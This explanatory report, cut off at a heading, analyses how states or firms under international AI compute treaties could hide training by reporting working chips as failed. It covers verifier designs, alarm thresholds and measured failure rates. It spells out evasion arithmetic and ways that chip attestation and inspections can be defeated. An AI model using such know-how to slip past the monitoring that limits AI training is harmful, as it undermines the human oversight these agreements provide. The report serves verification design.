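# How much AI compute could be hidden behind normal chip failures

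## What it means to hide compute behind chip failures

Several proposed international agreements would limit the computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. Training at the scale of the leading systems takes thousands of specialized chips, so a verifier, the inspectorate or state that checks compliance, could enforce the limit by tracking the chips. An evader is a state or firm that trains a prohibited system on monitored chips while appearing to comply. Because chips sometimes break, an evader could report working chips as broken and use them for this training. The hidden margin is the training compute that an evader could gain this way without setting off an alarm. There appears to be no published estimate of it, so any figure has to come from separate evidence on failure rates, fleet sizes and inspection.

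### Why agreements count chips

Most people who draft these agreements would rather regulate an AI system's abilities directly, but they use computation as a proxy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it. Computation is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers, and a training limit is the number of FLOP above which an agreement prohibits or regulates a training run. Nobody can inspect arithmetic after the fact, but inspectors can count the machines that perform it, and few companies make them. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC needs.

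Under the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), every cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips would have to sit in a facility open to inspectors. A well-funded university lab owns about 16 H100s' worth of computing power, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft. Each party would hand over a register with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The chips in a party's register are its declared fleet. Inventory audits and chain-of-custody records, both among the measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would help a verifier check the register against the racks.

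A register doesn't show what a chip has been doing since the last update. An attestation, a signed message that proves a chip's identity and reports its state, could help. The chip signs each message with a secret cryptographic key, and the verifier matches the signature to an entry in the register. This works only while the chip has power, a network connection and intact firmware. Scher and colleagues doubt that present chips are secure enough to rely on. They think two to five more years is a reasonable estimate for developing robust on-chip mechanisms, and until then they want inspectors, cameras and power measurements on site. The verifier would then notice a server that had stopped running instead of a missing message, but still wouldn't know why it had stopped.

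Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of such agreements into three tasks: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared chips. They are fairly optimistic about the monitored chips, because the verifier watches each one individually and, in the worst case, can have a whole facility's power cut off. Failures are a weak spot in this argument, because once an owner reports a chip as dead, the verifier knows the chip exists but can no longer see what it is doing.

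If every silent chip counted as a violation, the alarm would never stop and even an honest party could not comply, because in a fleet of a million chips some will always be down for a fault, a restart or a repair. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues comes close to zero tolerance in two articles. Article V counts broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. Article VII requires operators to power off any hardware that the verifier cannot adequately check, and requires inspectors or approved devices to keep confirming that it stays off. These rules would considerably reduce the amount of compute that could be hidden. But somebody still has to find each silent chip, establish that it is off and arrange its destruction, and neither article limits how many chips may be awaiting these steps at once.

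### The three events an evader could imitate

The mildest event is a brief disconnection. Attestations stop for minutes or hours because a cable, a switch or the software that relays the messages has failed. The chip may have been computing the whole time, so the verifier cannot assume it was idle.

In a reset, the chip or its server restarts after an error. Restarting wipes working memory, so unless the attestation system keeps its records elsewhere, the verifier may also lose part of the history of what ran before the restart. Disconnections and resets both count as outages, periods when a chip sends no attestations before returning to service.

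In a withdrawal, a party reports a chip as failed and permanently removes it from the declared fleet. A withdrawal or outage reported for a chip that still works is a false failure.

Withdrawing a chip yields far more hidden compute than a single outage. During an outage, the chip is available for only hours, stays in its rack under whatever cameras and power meters the verifier has installed, and must return to service before anyone gets suspicious. A withdrawn chip is available for as long as it lasts. It would take 8,760 one-hour outages to match one chip withdrawn for a year, and the *Methodology* for counting chip sales from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, puts the typical lifespan of an AI chip at three to six years. Whether outages are frequent enough to make up for being so short depends on measured failure rates.

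An evader can also move a withdrawn chip elsewhere, unless someone collects it first. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centers of roughly 10,000 H100s and above, while 100 H100s fit in a 12-meter container with nothing distinctive on the outside. If an evader took chips out of the building in small numbers, inspectors would therefore have to find hidden chips rather than monitor known ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden chips the hardest of their three tasks.

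### From chips to training compute

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak. The exact figure in the draft by Scher and colleagues is 989 trillion, in the 16-bit number format. Training runs get well below the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At an assumed utilization of 40%, one chip-year (one chip working for one year) comes to:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.40 × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 1.26 × 10²² FLOP

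One chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so an evader relying on outages alone would need about 700,000 chip-hours, or 80 chip-years, to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 800 chip-years, and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about 80,000.

The compute a hidden chip can provide depends on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, which they call "realistic but optimistic", and find that 16 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. That is 32 chip-years, compared with 80 under the 16-bit conversion. Their draft also counts 8-bit operations in full toward the limit. An evader who trained well in 8-bit could get about 2.5 times as much compute from each chip as the 40% figure implies, and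 readers who think this likely can scale up the estimates by that factor.

The number of chips an evader needs depends mostly on the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from the draft by Scher and colleagues and from three other 2025 proposals: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. The last column applies the 40% conversion to the level at which prohibition begins.

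| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing begins (FLOP) | Prohibition begins (FLOP) | H100 chip-years to reach the prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²⁴ | 80 |
| Scher and colleagues, further training of models that predate the agreement | 10²² (monitoring) | 10²³ | 8 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none specified | 10²⁵ | 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ (licensing) | 10²⁷ | 80,000 |
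| Aguirre | 10²⁵ (licensing) | 10²⁷ | 80,000 |

The main prohibitions span a factor of a thousand. The strictest, at 10²⁴ FLOP, is below what developers already spent on fairly ordinary models in 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 240 chip-years. An evader could also start from an existing model, and further training beyond the permitted amount would take eight H100s running for a year. One H100 could reach the monitoring level of 10²² FLOP in under ten months, but Scher and colleagues regard models trained at that scale as innocuous with current algorithms.

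Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre also limit speed, with prohibitions at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the peak output of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

### How many chips there are

Chips differ in computing power, so counts usually come in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that perhaps 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to get from sale to operation.

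Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If the cumulative total has kept the same pace, it stood near 32 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and will reach about 50 million by the end of the year. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives Epoch AI's July count for the sixty-odd largest sites as 12 million, roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute, which would imply a higher total of 44 million. But the count includes sites still under construction, which may inflate it. The end-2025 figure of 20 million is the safer base, though the stock has probably more than doubled since.

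A declared fleet of around a million is realistic for a single firm. Median estimates for December 2025 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) run from 615,000 H100-equivalents at SpaceXAI to 1.74 million at OpenAI, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million for OpenAI. These estimates count the chips that firms use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so under many agreements the cloud company would declare them, and its fleet would be larger. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, an average of nearly 3 million each.

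Compute is distributed more unevenly among states. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Bogaart and colleagues report a higher share from customs records, with about 10% of the compute shipped since 2022 going to China and 72% to the United States. On a base of 20 million H100-equivalents, the US share would be about 14 million. The ownership figure for China excludes smuggled chips. If those chips were never registered, they are outside the declared fleet, and no one needs to report false failures to hide them.

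A single large data center is a smaller case. The world's largest held about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 300,000 by June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest has been doubling every seven months.

Failures happen to physical chips, which differ in how much compute they provide. Broadcom, which builds Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI rates at 2 million H100-equivalents. An evader who falsely withdrew one chip from that batch would gain two and a half times as much compute as from withdrawing an H100. A verifier who counts failed chips without regard to model would miss this difference.

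### The hidden margin

If 5% of chips fail each year, a party can hide less than 5% of its chips by reporting working ones as failed, because its chips keep failing while it cheats. The chips that really are dead do no training, and they make up most of the failures it can plausibly report.

Take a declared fleet of 100,000 chips and some invented rates. The verifier treats an annual failure rate of 5% as normal (the accepted failure rate) and investigates any party that reports more than 5,000 failures in a year (the alarm threshold). Suppose 4,000 chips really do fail. The evader can then add 1,000 false failures before the alarm goes off, a fifth of what the simple multiplication suggests. If 5,000 chips really fail, it can add none. In general:

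room for false failures = alarm threshold − genuine failures

The hidden margin is the training compute gained from those false failures. In the example, it is at most 1,000 chip-years in the first year. It is less if the withdrawals are gradual, since a chip withdrawn in December adds only a few weeks of compute that year.

How much compute an evader can hide behind chip failures depends on how far the failure rate the verifier accepts exceeds the true rate, not on how high the true rate is. If chips fail at 9.5% a year and the verifier accepts 10%, the evader can hide half a percent of the fleet. If chips fail at 1% and the verifier accepts 5%, it can hide 4%, eight times as much, even though the fleet is far more reliable and the verifier's limit is lower. The evader knows the true rate better than the verifier does, because it runs the machines and keeps the repair logs. The verifier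 also has a reason to set a generous limit. Genuine failure rates vary from year to year and between chip models, so a verifier that set its limit exactly at the average would accuse honest parties about half the time.

The same subtraction works for outages, counted in chip-hours instead of chips. If the verifier accepts 50 silent hours per chip per year and genuine faults account for 45, the evader can hide five hours of use per chip per year.

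## Three views of how much failures could conceal

Little of the research on verifying AI agreements discusses broken chips. The researchers who mention failures were designing verification systems, and none of them quantifies the failures, so their views are best inferred from what their designs assume. Some designs imply that failures conceal little, because a loss large enough to matter would start an investigation. Others imply that small gaps are a concern because they add up. A third view is that the number of failures hardly matters as long as the verifier knows where every failed chip is. These views overlap, and some authors support more than one.

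### Failures conceal little

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system in which each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints with the owner's training records. An international directory lists who owns each chip and has to be updated when owners sell or damage chips. A footnote covers the scenario, which Shavit calls rare, in which one owner loses a large number of chips or they are destroyed beyond recognition. The verifier can then investigate whether the owner is lying.

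"Beyond recognition" is a strict standard because manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip itself, so an inspector can ask to see a dead chip as easily as a working one. To keep a chip out of the random draw, the owner has to claim that it no longer exists, and making that claim thousands of times will look suspicious. The owner can't avoid suspicion by refusing to cooperate either, since Shavit treats a refusal as a sign of guilt, as an auditor would.

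One version of the design also limits what an evader could gain from an outage. The chip sends each fingerprint to a server the verifier trusts, and cannot resume work until the server acknowledges it. At Shavit's example rate of one fingerprint every ten days, a disconnected chip could compute for ten days on average before it froze. This assumes the owner hasn't altered the chip. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access could defeat the chip's protections, and relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards.

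Shavit also accepts that small violations may go undetected. The system guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the chosen limit. Shavit's reasoning is that models improve slowly with extra compute, so missing a smaller excess may matter little. A verifier who disagreed could set the limit at half the level it cared about. Older chips and consumer hardware already limit how small a run the system can detect. If that minimum is high, a few hundred chips falsely reported as failed barely raise it.

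Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion by asking which methods stop working as the training limit falls. Hidden facilities become harder to find, but monitoring individual chips does not become harder. A server that stops reporting is equally visible whether the prohibited run needs a hundred chips or a hundred thousand. They attach two conditions. The agreement must cover only specialized AI chips and exclude older and general-purpose chips that have no built-in security. Sensors outside the chip may also have to check AI chips that lack such security, and it is an open question whether they can do so in every case.

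Some historical evidence supports this optimism. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to but never did. The serious failures of inspection involved facilities that states had not declared. Someone evading an AI agreement might likewise buy unregistered chips rather than fake failures in a building full of cameras, especially as Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million chips worldwide may be unaccounted for. But this argument weakens as the rest of the agreement gets stronger, because false failures become one of the few options left if the verifier monitors nearly all chips.

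A lower training limit doesn't change how well the monitoring works, but it makes each hidden chip more useful. At 40% utilization, 1,000 hidden chip-years would supply just over 1% of the compute for a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but enough for 12 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Small gaps add up

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart discuss a method called compute accounting. A data center operator lists what its chips did, the verifier confirms as much of the list as it can, and the operator then argues that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a violation. They call this "often a non-trivial argument". In one of their examples, which doesn't involve failures, chips repeat calculations during training to save memory, as they often do. An operator might therefore declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five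 times the strictest of the proposed training limits.

Failed chips make this accounting harder. If the verifier believes a failure report, it removes the chip's hours from the total, and any training the chip does goes uncounted. If it doesn't believe the report, the hours count as unverified, and an honest operator with ordinary breakdowns may be unable to prove that it did no hidden training.

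How much this matters depends on the compute limit. A fleet of 100,000 H100s provides 100,000 chip-years each year, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 80 of them. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account for more than 99.9% of its chip time. It could not do this if even 1% of the chips were out of service and the only evidence was its own claim. To rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in the same year, the operator would have to account for only a little over 20% of its chip time.

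Scher and Thiergart also consider states that would spend billions of dollars on evasion. They want verification to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. If training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, an evader that would otherwise have used its whole fleet must be held to less than 1% of it. An evader that could hide 4% would take only 25 times as long. They also warn that developers may be able to combine chips at many sites into one run, in which case an evader wouldn't need to hide them all in one place.

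Baker also notes that tolerated errors add up. He divides verification into two checks, one that there are not many chips in undeclared places and one that not many chips in declared places lack the required security features. A footnote adds that "many" has to mean a smaller number in each check than in the whole. A verifier willing to miss 1,000 chips on each check may miss 2,000 altogether, and any margin it accepts for failures adds to that total.

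The gaps can also add up across owners. Shavit worries that a government might make several firms each contribute a small share of their chips to one run, and suggests treating all owners worldwide as a single owner for sampling. The footnote about lost chips covers only one owner at a time. If ten firms each reported 500 false failures, the state behind them would have 5,000 chips, and perhaps no firm's losses would look unusual.

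Later work from MIRI goes further. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only their share of the total. They were responding to the suggestion that new chips will soon far outnumber existing ones, but the argument applies equally to failures. Even a 0.1% tolerance on a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents amounts to 20,000, enough for 250 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year. They also cite a historical trend of the compute needed for a given level of ability falling about threefold each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 80 chip-years today would take about 27 in a year's time and 9 the year after. Their draft treaty restricts AI research partly to prevent this.

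I think the arithmetic here is hard to dispute, but it can make evasion look easier than it is, because an evader who exploits every gap at once also has to avoid being caught every time.

### Custody of failed chips decides the matter

Baker's hypothetical agreement allows data-center chips only at production sites, in data centers, in storage, at facilities that destroy old chips, and, for a limited time, in transit between these. A failed chip must still be in one of these places. If the verifier can always inspect it, a high failure rate costs the owner money and gives them little opportunity to hide working chips. The danger comes at the end of a chip's life, and Baker names falsely reporting that chips have been melted as one way to divert them. The proposed remedies are to supervise the destruction or to store the chips until they are obsolete.

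Baker tentatively rates the whole system as highly reliable. It has at least five layers of defense against the use of many chips at undeclared locations, and some of them appear capable of catching an attempted violation at least 90% of the time. However, when estimating inspection costs, Baker assumes that a violation takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year, or roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. That is at least a hundred times the strictest limit, and a system that reliably detects 10,000 missing chips could easily fail to detect 80.

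*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and several colleagues, also emphasizes custody. The verifier would check the locations and owners of randomly chosen chips from manufacture to destruction. The aim is again to rule out large quantities of chips in undeclared clusters. For chips that stay in their racks, the verifier could use power sensors to look for work that the operator hasn't declared. A supposedly dead chip that draws no power isn't training anything, so it is fairly easy to check while it stays in place. Chips that have left the building are harder to check. Scher and Thiergart expect lost or stolen AI chips to look much like other computers from a distance.

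The best argument for custody may come from Cankaya's 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which isn't mainly about chip failures. Cankaya wants evasion to be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. In this account, deterrence works when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This favors the verifier, because an evader must avoid every mistake to stay hidden.

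A verifier can't tell from a technical anomaly alone whether it was an accident or cheating. Cankaya rejects zero tolerance as unworkable, but notes that deterrence weakens if an evader knows it can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction. Suppose a verifier notices 90% of false failures but can prove intent in only one in ten of those. The evader's risk of exposure for each false failure is then 9%, not 90%. An inspector with physical access to the chip can test whether it works, which should settle many of these cases.

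Cankaya wants the parties to test the system in advance to learn what its usual false alarms look like, and to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends in a finding of either error or malice. The paper leaves the details of that procedure open. It proposes an agreed limit on faults in the verification equipment, which could leak a bit of secret information each time it was made to malfunction, but it proposes no similar limit for failed AI chips.

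Taking custody of dead chips does little against outages, because an outage leaves no dead chip to collect and the verifier has to work out afterwards what the chip was doing. Even after a chip is withdrawn, an evader may be able to use it until someone collects it.

### Where the views part

Cankaya asks outright what scale of covert evasion would be consequential, and whether defeating a slowdown would take several secret training runs or just one. The answer depends partly on the agreement's training limit, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from authors having different limits in mind. Five other questions would still divide them if they agreed on the limit:

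1. How often do chips really fail, and how long do they stay offline? Shavit's alarm depends on heavy losses being rare. If a large owner loses thousands of chips in an ordinary year, a big loss is no longer a reason for suspicion.
2. How much training would the false failures cover? A verifier can live with a gap that yields a small fraction of a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart's concern is that the leftovers from several sources might together be enough for a whole one.
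3. Could an evader use the chips? Adding up hidden chips makes sense only if they can work on the same run. Chips that are scattered, partly faulty or back under observation within the hour may be worth much less than their number suggests.
4. Would it help an evader to break chips on purpose? The designs mostly take the failure rate as given, but an owner could try to push it up so that the verifier comes to accept more failures. Broken chips do no training, so it isn't obvious that this would pay.
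5. How much do alarms and inspections take away? If inspectors reach failed chips quickly and can tell which ones still work, even a generous alarm threshold may leave little to hide behind. If they can't, the threshold has to do most of the work.

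## How often AI chips fail and how long they stay offline

How much compute could be hidden behind false failure reports depends on the annual failure rate (the share of a fleet withdrawn as failed in a year) and the share of time that the other chips spend offline. Operators rarely publish either figure. They publish how often faults interrupt training, because an interruption idles thousands of chips at once. Some interruptions end with a technician removing a failed chip and others with a restart ten minutes later, so a verifier has to convert the published numbers into these two rates.

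### Where the 9% figure comes from

The best-known data come from Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The chips in such a run are synchronized, so a fault in one can stop them all.

Meta blamed 148 of the interruptions on faulty GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip that NVIDIA makes) and another 72 on the high-bandwidth memory in the same package. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance 32. Thirteen rarer causes, from power supplies to silent calculation errors, account for the other 78. Adding the GPU and memory faults together and scaling them up to a year gives the figure that people often quote:

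(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 chips × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9.1% a year

Meta's table contains an error, though it hardly affects this result. The table lists 148 GPU faults as 30.1% of the 419 interruptions, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The percentage is probably wrong and the count right, because the counts add up to 419, while the printed percentages add up to only 94.9% and correcting this one brings them to about 100%. If the count were wrong instead, there would have been 126 GPU faults and the annual figure would be 8.2%. Meta's statement that GPU issues caused 58.7% of the interruptions contains the same error, and the share based on the counts is 64%.

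A bigger problem is that the 9% includes many interruptions that leave the chip alive. The industry primer *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* explains the figure as roughly nine in every hundred units failing in a year, although it also warns that Meta's definition is broader than a count of dead chips. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the rest. That doesn't prove the chips recovered, since software can also move a run onto spare servers, but it does mean that the 220 interruptions shouldn't be read as a count of dead chips.

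A smaller and newer cluster shows how much the method can overstate the number of dead chips. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, over 55 days. The operators recorded 17 failures, and error codes from the GPU driver identified ten of them as GPU faults. The Llama 3 calculation would turn those ten into an annual failure rate of 13%, though with so few events, chance alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 6% to 24%. But NVIDIA's listed remedy was a chip reset for six of the faults, a server reboot for two and a software restart for two, and none called for a replacement. Some of those remedies may have failed, and operators do eventually replace a chip that keeps needing them, but the number of dead chips could have been close to zero.

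One faulty machine can also cause many interruptions, so an annual failure rate should count each broken part once. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta run in which 37 interruptions from calculation errors came from seven servers.

Interruption counts miss some chips that leave service, such as those that operators remove during planned maintenance or that die while idle. The number missed is hard to estimate, but unless it is very large, 9% is too high for the share of H100s that died.

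### Interruptions in other fleets

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in Meta's later run, which used about 32,000 GPUs. Of 678 interruptions, 155 came from high-bandwidth memory and 50 from faulty GPU computation. Assuming eight GPUs per server, this gives an annual GPU fault rate of 3.2%, compared with 9% for Llama 3 by the same calculation. Another 122 interruptions came from devices connected to the server's main processor over PCIe, including GPUs and storage drives. Counting all 122 as GPU faults would raise the rate to 5%.

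Meta credits the decline in GPU faults partly to isolating misbehaving GPUs aggressively. This complicates the comparison, because an operator that removes doubtful chips early will have fewer interruptions but may take more chips out of service. The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate on 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or 6.4 per 1,000 servers per day, which is nearly three times the rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs.

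*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 11 months of data from two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100s, the generation before the H100. It counted a failure when a job on more than 128 GPUs stopped either because its server failed or within minutes of a critical health check going off. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers per day and the smaller one had 2.34. Technicians also swapped GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster, so the interruption rate seems to track the replacement rate, at least between two clusters of the same design.

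Expressed in the same units, the rates are fairly close together:

| Fleet | Period | Event | Per 1,000 servers per day | Per 100 chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3: up to 16,384 H100s | 54 days | Unexpected stop of the training run | 3.8 | 17 |
| Meta, later run: about 32,000 GPUs | Roughly 10 weeks, inferred from the counts | Interruption of the training run | 2.3 | 10 |
| Meta, larger research cluster: 16,000 A100s | 11 months | Server failure that stopped a large job | 6.5 | 30 |
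| Meta, smaller research cluster: 8,000 A100s | 11 months | Server failure that stopped a large job | 2.3 | 11 |
| Lablup: 504 B200s | 55 days | Any failure in the operators' log, including slowdowns | 4.9 | 22 |

The highest failure rate is less than three times the lowest, across three generations of chips. But four of the five rows come from one company, and all of them mix chip faults with failures of software, cables and drives.

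Some earlier runs on smaller clusters did much worse. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that training the BLOOM language model on 384 GPUs involved one or two GPU failures a week, equivalent to 14% to 27% of the GPUs failing per year. Meta's training of an earlier model, OPT, had over 40 interruptions in two weeks on 992 A100s, or about one per chip per year. These high rates may reflect the teams' inexperience with new hardware more than the reliability of the chips.

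The largest count of failures comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) cites 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures there in three months. Without the number of chips, we can't calculate a failure rate, so the high count could reflect an unreliable fleet or just a very large one.

### How many chips never come back

The most direct evidence on how often chips are replaced comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 NVIDIA GPUs. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examined 855 days of Delta's error logs, mostly from 848 A40 and A100 chips. Six of the 848 had memory errors that the chip could detect but not correct, and four failed to swap a bad row of memory for a spare one. Cui and colleagues think the operators probably replaced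 these chips. Some chips may be in both groups, so that makes at most ten replacements for these faults in 2.3 years, or 0.5% of the 848 chips a year.

This is probably too low for a training fleet. It covers only memory faults, and Delta's A40s and A100s were busy about 40% to 50% of the time, while chips in a large training run work almost continuously. In a later version of the study, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) examined 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs and found that the H100's memory is less resilient than the A100's.

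Returns to the manufacturer offer another way to estimate the rate. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted* cites an NVIDIA employee who handles returned hardware and said the company can repair only about 60 of every 100 units. The GPU and its memory are bonded together, so a fault in one memory stack usually means scrapping the whole module. If every GPU and memory interruption in the Llama 3 run had led to a return, and NVIDIA had scrapped 40% of the returns, the loss would have been 3.6% of the fleet a year. The same calculation gives 1.3% for Meta's later run. Both figures depend on one person's recollection and on the generous assumption that resets never fixed the fault. They also exclude repaired chips, which left the owner's racks too and may go to a different owner after repair.

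Chip vendors don't publish how often their AI chips fail in use. The closest thing to a disclosure, according to the primer, is the money NVIDIA sets aside for warranty claims, which more than doubled in a year to about $2.81 billion in fiscal year 2026. The increase could reflect more failures, more chips sold or more expensive repairs, and the dollar amount can't be converted into a failure rate without the number of claims.

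The primer also found no failure rates for the chips that cloud companies design for themselves, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google has said that systems of 10,000 TPUs spend over 97% of their time on useful work. Borrill cites 99.98% availability for the TPU v4, or about 105 minutes of downtime a year for each pod (a large group of linked chips). Google can redirect the optical links in a pod around broken hardware, so a pod can stay available while individual chips fail.

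The primer also found no public field data for the GB200, which puts 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes the system as unreliable and notes downtime of its backplane, which connects the chips in a rack. That is a reason to expect more failures and downtime than with the H100, but it doesn't show how much more. None of these studies covers Huawei's Ascend chips, so rates from NVIDIA hardware may be a poor guide to a Chinese fleet.

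### How long chips stay offline

The time a training run loses to a fault is different from the time a chip is offline. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting a run on 100,000 GPUs takes up to ten minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, the chips would do useful training only 44% of the time. Meta's new method keeps most of the chips working while one group restarts. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises useful training time to 80%.

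The healthy chips stay on through all of this and could keep sending attestations. But if the attestations depended on the training software, every chip in the run would stop sending them at every restart, perhaps 80 times a day. A verifier could avoid most of these gaps by having the chips' firmware send the attestations.

Many faults wouldn't immediately stop a chip from communicating. In a breakdown of faults from ByteDance clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, reproduced by Lablup, memory errors account for 38.9%. The faults most likely to disconnect a chip are unreachable machines (6.0%), network cards that disappear from the system (5.7%) and GPUs that do the same (2.0%), together about one in seven faults. With other faults, the chip probably stops communicating when the operator takes the server out of service to fix it.

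A reset is quick on average. Cui and colleagues put the mean time to restore a Delta server at 0.3 hours and its availability at 99.5%, or about seven minutes of downtime a day. They assumed that every logged GPU error took a server down, which they call conservative. The GPU downtime they actually counted was lower, at 5,700 server-hours, or 0.13% of the roughly 4.2 million that 206 servers could have supplied over 855 days.

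Some delays are much longer than the average. In one incident on Delta, 23 hours passed between the decision to take a server out of service and the end of its reboot, because the operators first let the other jobs on it finish. The chips running those jobs would still have been sending attestations. In another case, a memory error continued for 17 days before anyone reset the GPU.

Lost network connections add very little downtime. Borrill reproduces an industry projection that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have a brief link failure every 12 minutes. That is one failure per chip every four or five years, and many last only milliseconds.

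Repairs take far longer than resets. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 72,550 repair tickets from four years of an unnamed operator's AI platform. It sorted faults by how many of four layers they affected: hardware, firmware, management software and the software that schedules repairs. Tickets confined to one layer took an average of 5.5 days to resolve, while the 528 tickets that spanned all four took 36.5 days. A ticket may stay open after the server is running again, so these averages probably overstate the time offline, but by days rather than weeks in most cases.

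How much time a fleet spends offline therefore depends mainly on how many faults need a repair. Suppose there are four faults per 1,000 servers per day, near the middle of the table above, or about 1.5 per server per year. Suppose also that a third of them need a repair lasting a week (168 hours) and the rest need a two-hour reset:

1.5 × (⅓ × 168 hours + ⅔ × 2 hours) ≈ 86 hours per server per year, or 1%

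The one-third is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. Servers would be offline 0.3% of the time if a tenth of faults needed a repair, and 2.9% if all of them did. At the failure rate of Meta's larger research cluster, with a week's repair for every fault, servers would be offline 4.6% of the time. The primer cites Microsoft's claim that 95% of its servers are in service across large fleets. This suggests that failures could keep 5% offline, though some of those servers may be undergoing planned maintenance or tests.

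Cui and colleagues also estimate that operators need 5% to 20% spare capacity to handle GPU failures. This range comes from a simulation and does not measure the share of chips that are broken at any time. They modeled a month-long job that needs 800 GPUs and cannot continue with one missing, and assumed a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. The job needed 160 spare GPUs, or 20%, when recovery from each failure took 40 minutes, and 5% when it took five minutes.

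Real operators stay near the bottom of that range. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers alongside 60 in use. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes a 65-billion-parameter language model, reports four spares alongside 60 servers in use, with hardware problems almost every week. The chips in these spares are healthy and sit idle until something breaks, so a verifier should expect attestations from them as it would from any other chips.

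### How far failures cluster

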